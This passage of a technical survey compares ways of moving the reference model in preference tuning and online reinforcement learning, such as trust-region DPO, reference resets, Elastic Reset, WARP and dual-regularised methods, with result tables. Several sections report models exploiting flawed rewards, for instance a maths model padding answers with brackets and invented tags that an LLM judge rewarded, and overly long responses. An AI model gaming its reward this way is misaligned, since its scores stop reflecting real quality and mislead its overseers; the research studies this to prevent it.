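References that updated faster did much worse. At 2.8B, trust-region DPO with K = 64 lost to ordinary DPO by 51.0% to 29.6% on dialogue and by 59.6% to 30.4% on summaries. With τ = 0.8, it lost on summaries by 75.4% to 19.0%. Setting τ to 0.9 or K below 16 made both training and generation unstable, so Gorbatovski and colleagues left those settings out of their tables.

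The hard-update results for summaries are hard to interpret. Training makes a single pass over 73,396 pairs, which takes about 573 steps at a batch size of 128. With K = 512, the reference therefore resets only once, about 61 steps before the end, and the run is ordinary DPO until then. The learning rate also declines linearly after a short warm-up. If it declines to zero, those last 61 steps account for little more than 1% of the run's summed learning rate, which seems too little to turn a tie into an 8-point win at 6.9B.

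Differences between training runs could account for some of this. The significance tests compare two tuned models on 500 prompts, so they don't show whether a second pair of runs would give the same result. For the 2.8B model with K = 512, the win on summaries is barely significant (p = 0.049), and it came after a search over several values of K. One KTO result looks even more like a difference between runs. On dialogue, where a run lasts about 1,256 steps, K = 1,024 also gives a single late reset, and that model lost to ordinary KTO by 79.0% to 11.8%. The model with K = 512, which gives two resets, won by 40.4% to 33.6%.

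### Results with Llama 3

The largest gains came from Llama 3 8B, tuned on UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions and rated responses. AlpacaEval 2 scores a model by how often GPT-4 prefers its answers to those of a baseline model, and the length-controlled version corrects for GPT-4's bias toward long answers. Ordinary DPO had a length-controlled score of 18.2%, compared with 27.3% for soft updates with τ = 0.8 and 27.7% for hard updates with K = 32. With soft updates, IPO rose from 14.4% to 29.5%, but KTO rose only from 14.2% to 14.7%. These runs take about 478 steps, so K = 32 resets the reference 14 times.

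Gorbatovski and colleagues took the scores for ordinary DPO from an earlier paper whose set-up they copied, so a difference in training could in principle explain the gap. Their own sweep makes this less likely, because with the slowest soft updates they tried (τ = 0.1 and 0.2), trust-region DPO scored 17.2% and 16.8%, close to the 18.2% the earlier paper reported for ordinary DPO.

In the same sweep, K = 32 surprisingly scored 10 points higher than τ = 0.1, even though the two references lag the live model by similar amounts, about 16 steps on average for K = 32 and about 10 for τ = 0.1. The Pythia models show the same mismatch, since K = 64 lost badly on dialogue and τ = 0.1 roughly tied. Rounding is one possible cause. If the software stores the reference in 16-bit numbers, a tenth of a very small weight change can round to zero, leaving the reference unchanged. A τ above one half would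 round towards the live weights instead.

The judge is a further reason for caution, because GPT-4 also scored the responses in UltraFeedback, as Liu and colleagues describe. The training labels and the final scores therefore come from the same family of models, and a model that learned to exploit GPT-4's scoring would do better on this test. On MixEval, a mixture of knowledge and reasoning tests, DPO averaged 71.2% and the two trust-region versions 71.1% and 71.3%, so the 9-point gain in GPT-4's preferences came with no visible change in accuracy on these tests. The Pythia experiments do not share this weakness, because people chose the preferred responses in that data, but their gains were smaller.

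### Comparison with a weaker penalty

A fixed reference with a smaller β also lets a model move further, so the gains might come from the looser constraint alone. Liu and colleagues measured how much a looser constraint helps by tuning two models with a range of β and scoring them on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2:

| β | Mistral 7B (%) | Tulu 2 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 |
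| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | degenerate |

Lowering β below the usual 0.1 gained one or two points, but lowering it slightly further lost them again. The second model did best at β = 0.02, and its quality collapsed at 0.005, only a factor of four lower.

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared the two ways of loosening the constraint. They tuned Pythia 2.8B on the dialogues with several values of β, measured the KL divergence from the initial model, and had GPT-4 rate the responses to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence, correctness and harmlessness. The methods scored about the same close to the initial model. Further away, ordinary DPO's scores began to decline, while those of the trust-region versions kept improving for longer and reached a higher peak. The moving reference thus let the model drift further from its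 starting point, with less loss of quality at a given distance.

Ordinary DPO needed β = 0.01 to reach the same KL divergence that the trust-region versions reached with β = 0.03. With K = 512, a run on the dialogues consists of two full rounds and a partial third, and the β/k rule for three rounds predicts exactly this factor of 3. The match may be a coincidence, since the rounds are short and the soft-update version used the same β. At equal KL divergence, both the chosen and the rejected responses were more probable under trust-region DPO, so less probability had moved to responses outside the data. This result fits the original motivation better than the argument about curvature does. However, when β was lowered to 0.01 with soft updates, the model began to repeat words.

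### A rerun that found no gain

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested trust-region DPO again in 2026 as a baseline for its own method. It uses the Reddit summaries with a separate reward model as the gold standard. That model labelled the training pairs and later judged how often each tuned model's summary beat the one in the dataset:

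| Model | DPO (%) | Trust-region DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9 | 45.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0 | 66.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 48.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 71.6 | 73.4 |

Resets changed results by less than 2 points in either direction. The two studies overlap only for Pythia 2.8B on summaries, where the original gain was small and barely significant, so the rerun contradicts little of the earlier evidence. The rerun did not test the larger models or the general instructions that produced the biggest gains.

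The rerun also used different data. It used 278,496 pairs of responses written by the initial model and labeled by a consistent judge, while the original used about a quarter as many pairs, labeled by humans. A moving reference may help less when the pairs are the model's own responses. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned the instruction-following version of Llama 3 on its own responses, soft updates raised DPO's AlpacaEval 2 score only from 40.3% to 43.5%. But KTO gained more in that setting than in the other setting, and the instruction-following model started from a much higher score. The penalty strength may matter too, but the paper on the rerun lists the tested values only for reinforcement learning.

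In the 2026 paper's online experiments, which train against a reward model, resets usually helped a great deal. According to the paper, resets steer training away from sharp, inaccurate peaks in the reward, and DPO has no such peaks to avoid because it has no separate reward model. This would explain the tie, but not the gains with Llama 3.

### Image generators and a limit on the reference

In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) tried the same idea on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which makes images by removing noise step by step. DPO for such models replaces log-probabilities with errors in predicting the noise. The model's preference for the chosen image grows if its error, relative to the reference's, falls more or rises less on that image than on the rejected one. They trained the model for 1,000 steps on pairs of images that people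 had ranked.

When the reference was reset every 32 steps, the model lost its ability to produce plausible images. Resets every 64 or 128 steps did less damage. Kang and colleagues suggest that frequent resets move the reference so far from the pretrained model that it also generates poor images, and penalizing distance from it then offers no protection. The loss may also contribute, as it does with text, because it can fall while the errors on both images rise, as long as the rejected image's error rises faster. With a fixed reference, the gradient weights shrink and the errors rise more slowly, but each reset starts the process again.

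Their remedy limits how far the reference can move, instead of constraining the live model. They periodically estimate the reference's divergence from the pretrained model, using the difference between the two models' noise-prediction errors on a few preferred images. Once the estimate passes a threshold, they freeze the reference, and the rest of the run is ordinary DPO with a fixed reference that differs from the pretrained model. This limit acts only when the threshold is passed, whereas the pull-back toward the initial model in the theory acts at every round.

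With the limit in place, image quality recovered and the results surpassed those of ordinary DPO. The tuned model beat the pretrained one on 69.4% of images with a fixed reference and 76.8% with the limited moving reference, averaged over five automatic scorers. Adding a different weighting of the noise levels raised this to 78.8%. In the full method, making the limit's threshold five times smaller gave 74.8%, and making it five times larger gave 71.5%.

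Other ways of loosening the constraint on ordinary DPO helped little or made results worse. Cutting β to a fifth of its value left the average below 70%, as did resetting the reference to the pretrained model whenever it passed the threshold. Multiplying the learning rate by five reduced the average to 24.4%. Moving the reference moderately therefore helped in a way that weakening the penalty did not, but only while the distance from the pretrained model stayed small.

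### References ahead of the live model

A reference can be a separate model instead of an older version of the one being trained. In 2024, Liu and colleagues replaced the usual reference, the initial model, with more capable language models. This improved the results only when the stronger reference resembled the model being trained, probably because similar models share an architecture or pretraining data.

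Pan and colleagues create a reference by first tuning the initial model with DPO, or with SimPO, a related method that uses no reference. They then start again from the initial model and train it on the same pairs, with the tuned model as the reference. This reference, which they call a guide, has already been tuned on the pairs when the live model takes its first step.

The guide changes which pairs count most. In ordinary DPO, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. Suppose the first round raised the log-odds of one pair by 20 and lowered those of another by 10. With β = 0.05, the second round starts with weights of σ(1) = 0.73 and σ(−0.5) = 0.38. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs the model was able to learn in the first round and less to pairs that conflict with the rest.

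In the idealised theory, this method has the same optimum as a reset followed by a second round, because the optimum depends on the reference and not on the starting weights. For the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, the best settings were β = 0.005 in the first round and 0.05 in the second. The exponents r/β add up to 200r + 20r, which is equivalent to a single round at β of about 0.0045. This total is only 10% larger than the first round's exponent, so any sizeable gain has to come from the path that training takes.

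The gains were modest but fairly consistent. From a DPO baseline, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 10.5% to 12.5% for that model and from 36.3% to 39.3% for its instruction-following version. Two passes of ordinary DPO, which took the same computing time, reached 11.0% and 35.2%. The comparison lacks a run that continues from the tuned model after a reset, so it cannot show whether going back to the initial model helps.

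Trust-region DPO with frequent updates makes the weights of the pairs nearly equal, and a guide makes them less equal, yet both raised AlpacaEval 2 scores, so equal weighting alone is unlikely to explain the gains. Both methods also keep the weights from shrinking as much as they do under ordinary DPO. Pan and colleagues found that the average weight at the end of training was higher with a guide than without one.

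## Experiments that move the reference in online reinforcement learning

In online tuning, the model generates new responses throughout training, and a reward model or an automatic check scores them. Training can therefore find responses that the reward overrates and make them more common, which is less directly possible with a fixed set of preference pairs. If a moving reference lets a policy gradually exploit flaws in its reward, online experiments should show it.

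### Measuring over-optimisation

Asking people to judge every checkpoint of a training run would be slow and expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the people with a large reward model, the gold model. It labels the preference pairs, a smaller proxy model learns from those labels, and the policy trains against the proxy. The gold model can then score as many checkpoints as the researchers like. For reinforcement learning, they found that the gold score roughly follows

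$$R(d) = d\,(c_1 - c_2 \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where the KL divergence is from the initial policy and c₁ and c₂ depend on the size of the proxy model, among other things. The curve peaks at d = exp(c₁/c₂ − 1). Over-optimisation begins at that point.

Gao and colleagues also found that a penalty with a fixed reference did not raise this curve. The penalty made the policy stop earlier along the curve, much as ending the run early would. A moving reference could carry the policy further along the same curve, as a smaller β would, or it could let the policy reach a higher gold score at the same distance.

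### Reference resets with a gold judge

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies this design to summaries of Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. Its online runs use a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the method samples a group of eight responses and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. Training then makes the above-average responses more likely and the others less likely. The loss also includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

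The scores are again win rates against the summaries in the dataset:

| Model | Before tuning (%) | GRPO, fixed reference (%) | GRPO, reference resets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets raised the scores of three models by 8 to 16 points but did not improve the fourth, which already had the best score with a fixed reference. The table has no error bars, and with resets the 1B Pythia model beat the 2.8B one, so a difference of a point or two probably means little, though a 16-point gain is harder to attribute to chance.

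The two methods used different values of β. For Pythia 1B, the search covered values from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. Each round of a reset run therefore penalized movement away from the reference about five times as strongly as the fixed-reference run did, but the policy could move further over several rounds because the reference was reset between them.

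### Why a smaller β does not do the same

Under the β/k rule, k completed rounds at β should equal one round at β/k. The paper tests this rule in three ways with Pythia 1B.

The broadest test compares resets with fixed references at a range of β, plotting the gold score against the KL divergence from the initial model. No fixed reference matched the resets. A closer comparison uses a fixed reference at β = 0.06 and resets every 200 steps at β = 0.3. Under the rule, the two policies should be equal after five rounds (1,000 steps). The paper compares them at 1,200 steps, when the proxy rewards were indeed similar but the gold reward was much higher with resets.

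The remaining test keeps the initial model as the reference and lowers the penalty to β/i in round i, so that each round has the same optimum as it would with resets. This schedule did better than a constant β but worse than the resets. According to the paper, this is because a reset, unlike a weaker penalty, holds the policy near the good region it found in the previous round.

The difference is easy to quantify. Let π* be the common optimum of round i, and suppose the earlier rounds reached theirs. Up to a constant, the two objectives are

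$$\text{reset: } -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*), \qquad \text{schedule: } -\frac{\beta}{i}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The reset and scheduled objectives have the same optimum, π*, but in round 5 the reset objective penalizes divergence from it five times as heavily. Reward estimates from small groups of responses are noisy, and this noise keeps pushing the policy away from π*. Near the optimum, with ordinary gradient steps and the same noise, the average KL divergence from π* is inversely proportional to its weight in the objective, so by round 5 it would be five times as large under the schedule. A reset run can reach a distant optimum without ever training under a weak penalty.

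This plausibly explains at least part of the gap, without any assumption about the shape of the reward. Averaging random errors over several rounds, as in mirror descent, may also contribute.

### The argument from flat regions

The paper proposes a different mechanism, in which resets lead training to regions where the reward model is more accurate. It argues that training with small gradients favours flat optima, where a small change in the weights hardly changes the expected reward, and that small changes in the response should hardly change the proxy reward there either. It adds that if the true reward varies smoothly, a proxy that gives very different scores to two similar responses must be wrong about them.

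The last step comes with a bound. Suppose the true rewards of two responses within distance δ of each other differ by at most Lδ. Let P be the probability that two responses from the policy are that close and yet have proxy rewards more than K apart, with K larger than Lδ. The reward model's Bradley–Terry loss then exceeds the best possible loss by at least

$$2\,\left[\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\right]^2 P$$

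For K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10%, the bound is only 0.013, compared with a loss of 0.69 for a model that guesses at random. The bound also shows only that steep differences imply errors, not that flatness implies accuracy. The argument therefore gives no protection against smooth flaws, such as a reward model slightly overrating every additional sentence. The paper acknowledges that flat but incorrect maxima could even attract the method. Its proof also assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas a language model picks discrete tokens.

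The supporting measurements come from a Pythia 1B run. After each reset, the proxy reward rose quickly and the gradient became large. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, and so did the reward model's error on the policy's current summaries and the sharpness of the optimum, measured by how much the reward fell under 32 random changes to the weights. The next round could then start from a policy that the reward model scored more accurately.

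These quantities moved together, but that doesn't establish which caused which. A more direct test is to penalise the size of the gradient, with no reference policy. This method, gradient regularisation, is the paper's main proposal. If flatness explains the success of resets, gradient regularisation should do about as well as resets on the same task. In an ablation on Pythia 1B summaries, its best score was 58.4%, against 78.1% for resets and 62.2% for a fixed reference. The runs may have differed in length, so the comparison is loose, but a gap of about 20 points suggests that resets do something besides finding flat regions.

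### Longer rounds and other tasks

On this account, a reset should come well after the reward has levelled off, because the gradient keeps shrinking past that point. The paper varied the number of steps between resets in runs of 1,500 steps. Longer rounds generally gave a higher gold score for the same distance from the initial model. Rounds of 400 steps took too much computing time, and the main experiments use 200.

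Longer rounds also mean fewer resets. A 1,500-step run fits 7.5 rounds of 200 steps or 3.75 rounds of 400, so at β = 0.3 the β/k rule gives final penalties of 0.04 and 0.08. Doubling K therefore halves the accumulated tilt and also lets each round settle. Target networks involve a similar tradeoff between solving each inner loop accurately and updating often, but in value learning more updates bring the estimates closer to a correct answer.

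The gains did not carry over to AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the training pairs there and also judged the results:

| Method | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (%) | Qwen 2.5 1.5B (%) | Qwen 2.5 3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| Fixed reference | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
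| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

Resets were slightly better than a fixed reference for the smallest model and worse for the other two. The runs were short: 500 steps for the smallest and largest models and 1,000 for the middle one, and early stopping could end them sooner. With a reset every 200 steps, a 500-step run has two resets and ends halfway to the third. Early stopping also reduces the harm from over-optimisation under every method, so a better method has less harm to prevent.

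For the 1.5B model, the researchers ran the entire process twice more, including fine-tuning the initial model and training the reward model. The scores were 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5% with a fixed reference, and 22.3%, 27.1% and 42.4% with resets, so the averages were nearly equal at 30.4% and 30.6%. With the most accurate of the three reward models, resets beat both the fixed reference and gradient regularisation, but they did worse than gradient regularisation when the reward model was weaker. This is to be expected from a method that amplifies whatever the reward model scores highly. It is a drawback in a safeguard, which people need most when the reward model is poor.

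The same paper also tests an easily fooled reward, but without a moving reference. The researchers trained two Qwen models on school mathematics, with rewards from either an exact check of the answer or the opinion of a small language model that could see the correct solution. With the exact check, the 1.5B model got 72.9% of test problems right without a penalty and 72.4% with a fixed reference. With the language model as judge, it got 1.9% right without a penalty, down from 37.5% before training, and 55.5% with a fixed reference. In the smaller model's unpenalised runs, the policy filled its answers with brackets and invented formatting tags, which the judge rewarded. A run with resets would have shown how long a moving reference delays this kind of collapse.

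### An averaged reference for search tasks

Zhang and Ba use soft updates instead, on tasks where the reward is hard to fool. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine, and they also changed how training estimates the KL penalty. Their results separate the two changes:

| Method | Average accuracy on seven question sets (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO, fixed reference | 31.2 |
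| GRPO, soft-updated reference | 34.8 |
| The same, with the new estimator of KL(π‖π_ref) | 36.4 |
| The same, with an added term that favours randomness | 42.5 |
| Soft-updated reference, with the new estimator of KL(π_ref‖π) | 42.3 |

The moving reference alone added 3.6 points, and accuracy rose on all seven sets, though by only 0.3 points on one. Switching to the new estimator of KL(π_ref‖π) added another 7.5 points, so about two thirds of the total gain came from the estimator.

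GRPO normally estimates the penalty at each position from the one token the model sampled. The new estimator computes it exactly for the 32 most likely tokens and estimates the rest by sampling. Each position then provides information about many possible tokens, as when one model learns from another's full set of probabilities. The runs with the last method in the table also used half the learning rate, but that is unlikely to explain the gain, since the version with the randomness term did equally well at the normal rate.

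The effects of the two changes are harder to separate in the mathematics results. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 50.3% on six test sets after GRPO and 52.8% after the new method. Zhang and Ba credit the gain to the moving reference in their discussion, but to both changes together in their abstract. Their table reports scores for the two changes only in combination, so it is unclear how much of the 2.5-point gain comes from the moving reference.

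They also report a higher chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. This is relevant to concentration collapse because a model that gives the same answer every time gains nothing from further attempts. This improvement, too, can be attributed to the moving reference only if those runs kept the usual estimator.

### How far the averaged reference moves

In a sweep with the new estimator, τ = 0.01 gave the best results and beat a fixed reference. The updates happen every ten steps, so the time constant is about 1,000 steps. The initial weights still make up a share 0.99^(t/10) of the reference after t steps. If the live weights move at a steady speed, it is also possible to calculate how far the reference has followed them:

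| Training steps | Share of initial weights in the reference | Distance moved by the reference, relative to the live model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 5% |
| 300 | 74% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 68% |

In a run of a few hundred steps, this reference is still mostly the initial model. After 300 steps the live model is 86% as far from the reference as from its starting point. The KL penalty grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the penalty is about 75% of what it would be with a fixed reference. The natural control would be a fixed reference with a slightly smaller β.

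These experiments are therefore encouraging evidence for a slow reference over a short run, but they provide little evidence about a run several time constants long, when the initial model has almost no weight in the average. If the reward checks the final answer, drifting far from the initial model could still be harmless, as the theory's example of a model restricted to its correct answers shows.

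### What the penalty actually penalises

The estimator also matters for the theory. The formula π_ref exp(r/β) is the optimum under a penalty on the reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref). Zhang and Ba show that GRPO's usual sampled estimate of this penalty has the right value on average, but its average gradient is that of the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), which averages over the reference's outputs instead of the live policy's.

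For a single choice between outputs, the optimum under a forward penalty is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Consider again the example with outputs A, B and C, where C is an exploit with an initial probability of 0.1% and β = 0.5. One round with the reverse penalty raises C to 0.4%. One round with the forward penalty raises it to 27%, and a second round after a reset raises it to 56%. The forward KL gives C almost no weight because the reference almost never produces it. It strongly discourages the policy from abandoning outputs that the reference likes, but does little to stop a rare output from becoming common.

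This may be why the forward version suits the search tasks. When the reward is reliable, a rare output with a high score is usually a good answer, so it helps if the policy can adopt it quickly without losing the alternatives. Zhang and Ba found that the policy was more random under the forward penalty than under the reverse one for most of training. Under a flawed reward, the forward penalty would also let the policy adopt an exploit sooner once training had found it.

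The β/k rule is also only approximate for a forward penalty. In the example, two rounds at β = 0.5 give C 56%, but one round at β = 0.25 gives it 63%. The reset experiments on summaries used the standard GRPO penalty from a widely used software library, and that penalty probably has the gradient of a forward penalty. This could explain some of the disagreement between resets and the β values that the rule treats as equivalent.

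### Elastic Reset and WARP

Two older methods also combine averaged weights with online tuning, and both return to the initial model in some way. *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2023) keeps the reference fixed and moves the live model back instead. It maintains an exponential moving average of the live weights. Every K steps, it replaces the live model with this average and resets the average to the initial model.

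Restarting the average limits the drift. Suppose training moves the live weights a distance D in each cycle, always in the same direction, and the average has a time constant equal to the length of a cycle. If x is the distance from the initial model at the start of a cycle, then the next cycle starts at

$$x' = 0.63\,x + 0.37\,D$$

Repeating this brings x to D, and the live model never gets more than about 2D from where it began, however many cycles follow. With reference resets, by contrast, ten rounds of steady movement take the model ten times as far as one. Elastic Reset also averages the weights over the cycle, which smooths out some of the noise. Noukhovitch and colleagues reported that it earned higher rewards and drifted less than their baselines on translation, film reviews and a technical question-answering chatbot.

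WARP, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a soft-updated reference during each round of tuning. It trains several policies this way, merges their weights, and then moves the merged weights part of the way back towards the round's starting weights. The result is the starting point for the next round. The partial return reduces the drift in each round, but the model can still move further from the original over successive rounds because the starting point advances. Ramé and colleagues used WARP to tune Google's Gemma models and reported higher rewards at a given KL divergence.

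In Zhang and Ba's search experiments, WARP averaged only 10.6%, barely above the 5.9% of the untrained model and far below ordinary GRPO. Since their own method also has a soft-updated reference, they blame the way WARP applies its penalty. WARP penalises the log-probability ratio of the whole response, whereas GRPO penalises each token separately. Write ρₙ for the log-ratio between the live model and the reference at token n. The penalty's gradient then multiplies that token's own gradient by

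$$\text{whole response: } \sum_{m \ge n} \rho_m, \qquad \text{single token: } \rho_n$$

In a response of 1,000 tokens with a log-ratio of 0.01 each, the first token has a weight of 10 under the first rule and 0.01 under the second. The first rule, which uses the whole response, gives the correct gradient for the KL objective. But it includes the log-ratios of all later tokens in an early token's weight, and this sum is very noisy over a long chain of reasoning.

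The explanation is reasonable, but the comparison does not isolate it. Running GRPO with a soft-updated reference and a whole-response penalty would isolate it. PPO implementations often add the penalty to the reward, which also penalizes early tokens for divergence at later ones, and PPO scored 30.3% in the same table. If that PPO run added the penalty to the reward, the level at which the penalty applies cannot fully explain WARP's poor result. WARP was originally tested on chatbot responses, which are much shorter than a series of searches.

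### Keeping both references

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested the two-penalty scheme on language models. It put a share ρ of the total penalty β on the initial model and 1 − ρ on the current policy, which is equivalent to mixing the two models' log-probabilities in those proportions.

Their method, dual-regularised advantage regression (DAR), turns the objective into weighted fine-tuning. The current policy π_t writes several responses to each prompt, and training makes each response more likely in proportion to

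$$\left(\frac{\pi_0(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}\right)^{\rho} \exp\!\left(\frac{A(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where A is the response's reward above the average for its prompt, rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1 across the batch. The first factor shrinks the weight of responses that have become much more likely than they were under the initial model. A cap on the product, with 20 the best value in their tests, prevents a few responses from dominating.

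He and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three tasks, with a larger Qwen model supplying the rewards and GPT-4 Turbo judging how often the responses beat those of the initial model:

| Task | GRPO (%) | DAR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 83.0 | 98.3 |
| Helpful dialogue | 86.9 | 93.2 |
| Harmless dialogue | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| Mean | 85.2 | 92.4 |

Most of the difference in the mean comes from the summaries. In a second set of runs, with a newer Qwen model, a different source of rewards and GPT-5.1 as the judge, DAR scored 82.6% and GRPO 75.2%, so the result doesn't depend on one judge or one model.

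But DAR differs from GRPO in its loss as well as in its references. When He and colleagues applied the same two penalties with ordinary reinforcement learning instead of weighted fine-tuning, the reward collapsed during training. Their comparison within PPO is a fairer test of the second reference. On helpful dialogue, standard PPO beat the initial model 80.9% of the time, and a version with both penalties and PPO's usual clipping did so 90.4% of the time. The model that judged this test also supplies the rewards in the main experiments, so some of the gain could come from better exploiting that model's preferences.

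He and colleagues argue that ordinary PPO confines the policy to the overlap of two regions, one around the initial model and one around the current policy, and that this overlap shrinks as training proceeds. But the region around the current policy moves with it, so only the penalty on the initial model, with strength βρ, limits how far the policy can end up from that model. In the ablations, β is fixed at 0.05 and ρ at 0.1, so the strength is 0.005, which is a very loose limit for rewards with a standard deviation of 1.

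The cap also changes how the initial model affects training. At β = 0.05, a response only 0.15 standard deviations above average would reach the cap of 20 without the first factor. If a response has become e^50 times as likely as it was initially, as a long one can, the first factor raises that threshold to 0.4 standard deviations. Responses above the threshold get the full weight however far they have drifted. DAR with these settings therefore resembles fine-tuning on the model's own above-average responses, and the initial model mainly affects those close to average.

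Even this weak pull affected the results. As He and colleagues lowered ρ, performance rose and responses became longer. At ρ = 0, when only the moving reference remained, the model exploited its reward by writing needlessly long responses, 8% of which never reached an end marker. Removing the initial model, with the rest of the method unchanged, produced the kind of failure that the theory predicts.

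Their plots of reward against KL divergence are less informative about drift. For DAR, the horizontal axis shows the weighted mixture of the two penalties, while for the other methods it shows the divergence from the initial model. With ρ = 0.1, a live model that is close to its recent copy but at a KL divergence of 50 from the initial model appears at about 5. DAR's apparent advantage at low KL therefore does not show that it stays closer to the initial model.

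Image generators provide evidence on how fast the second reference should move. Zhu and colleagues tested their pair of penalties on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with two rewards. One measures whether software can read the text in an image, and the other whether the image contains the requested objects in the right arrangement. They checked the results with ImageReward, a model of human preferences that played no part in this training:

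| Method | Legible text | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Flow-GRPO, no penalty | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Flow-GRPO, fixed reference | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| DiffusionNFT, moving reference | 0.97 | −0.81 |
| Zhu and colleagues, both references | 0.92 | 0.87 |

DiffusionNFT, an earlier method, had the highest score on the reward it trained on and by far the lowest on the independent check, even though Zhu and colleagues took its results from an early checkpoint, before the worst of the exploitation. Their own method kept ImageReward at its original level. The clearest evidence for the effect of a fixed penalty comes from the two Flow-GRPO rows, where adding the penalty lowered legibility by 0.01 and raised ImageReward by 0.37.

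Guidance is another possible reason for the better images, besides the fixed reference. The reference in Zhu and colleagues' method is the pretrained model with guidance, so the penalty also trains the tuned model to imitate guided sampling. Advantage weighted matching, another method in their comparison, scored −0.64 on ImageReward without guidance and 0.96 with it, while legibility stayed almost the same.

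The moving reference had very different settings in the two tasks. For legible text, τ started at 0.75 and fell to 0.001 within the first 150 of 720 steps, after which the reference was almost frozen. For the arrangement of objects, τ started at 0.9 and was still above 0.5 at the end, so the reference stayed within an update or two of the live model and could hardly have restrained its drift. Yet the object score rose from 0.63 to 0.93 and ImageReward from 0.87 to 0.98. So with a fixed penalty in place, a fast reference was harmless on that task, although it ruined the images in the legible-text test.

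## Self-distillation: when the moving copy supplies the training target

In preference tuning, the reference policy is only the point from which a penalty measures how far the model has moved. In on-policy self-distillation, a copy of the model supplies the training target itself. The model answers a prompt, a copy with extra information in its prompt computes its own probabilities for every token of that answer, and training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. This makes the copy the closest counterpart of a target network in language model training.

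### One model as student and teacher

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher, which is usually larger. In self-distillation, the teacher is the student's own network, with current or older weights, and its main advantage is that it is given some information c that the student doesn't have. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) puts an expert's answer to the same question in the teacher's prompt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) presents self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which uses feedback on the student's attempt, such as an error message from running its code, or a correct solution from another attempt.

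Both methods start from the same loss. With θ for the student's weights and θ⁻ for the teacher's, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\theta^-}(\cdot|x, c, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where y_{<t} is the response up to token t. No gradient flows through the teacher. The student writes the responses, so the data are on-policy, which leaves two members of the deadly triad: approximation and bootstrapping.

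In one example from Hübotter and colleagues, a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback in its prompt, the same model assigns a lower probability to the end of the range it wrote, while its probabilities for most other tokens hardly change. Training can therefore correct the mistake where it occurred, whereas GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage.

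### An implied reward that can accumulate

Shenfeld and colleagues connect this loss to penalised tuning. They assume that a policy π_k with a demonstration in its prompt is already close to the optimum of a tuning round that starts from π_k and uses it as the reference. The demonstration then implies a reward:

$$\frac{r(x,y,c)}{\beta} = \log \pi_k(y|x,c) - \log \pi_k(y|x) + \text{const}$$

They checked the assumption on a tool-use task with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Adding demonstrations to the prompt raised the success rate from 42% to 100%. The prompted model's KL divergence from the untrained model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 after ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations.

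On this account, updating the teacher works like a reference reset. Let s be the amount that the extra information adds to a response's log-probability. With a frozen teacher, the student converges to π₀eˢ. If the student is instead copied into the teacher after every round, it reaches π₀e^{ks} after k rounds, assuming s stays the same. With an EMA teacher, the student reaches π₀e^{(1+τt)s} after t steps, provided it keeps up with the moving target.

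In value learning, the discount factor prevents this kind of accumulation because each Bellman target includes only a fraction γ of the copy's estimate. With a moving teacher, the target uses the teacher's log-probabilities at full weight, as if γ were 1.

But s can shrink during training. Once the student gives the right answer unaided, showing the teacher that answer changes little, and the student stops drifting towards it. Drift keeps accumulating only where the extra information still affects the teacher's output, such as in how confident the teacher sounds.

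### Frozen, live and averaged teachers

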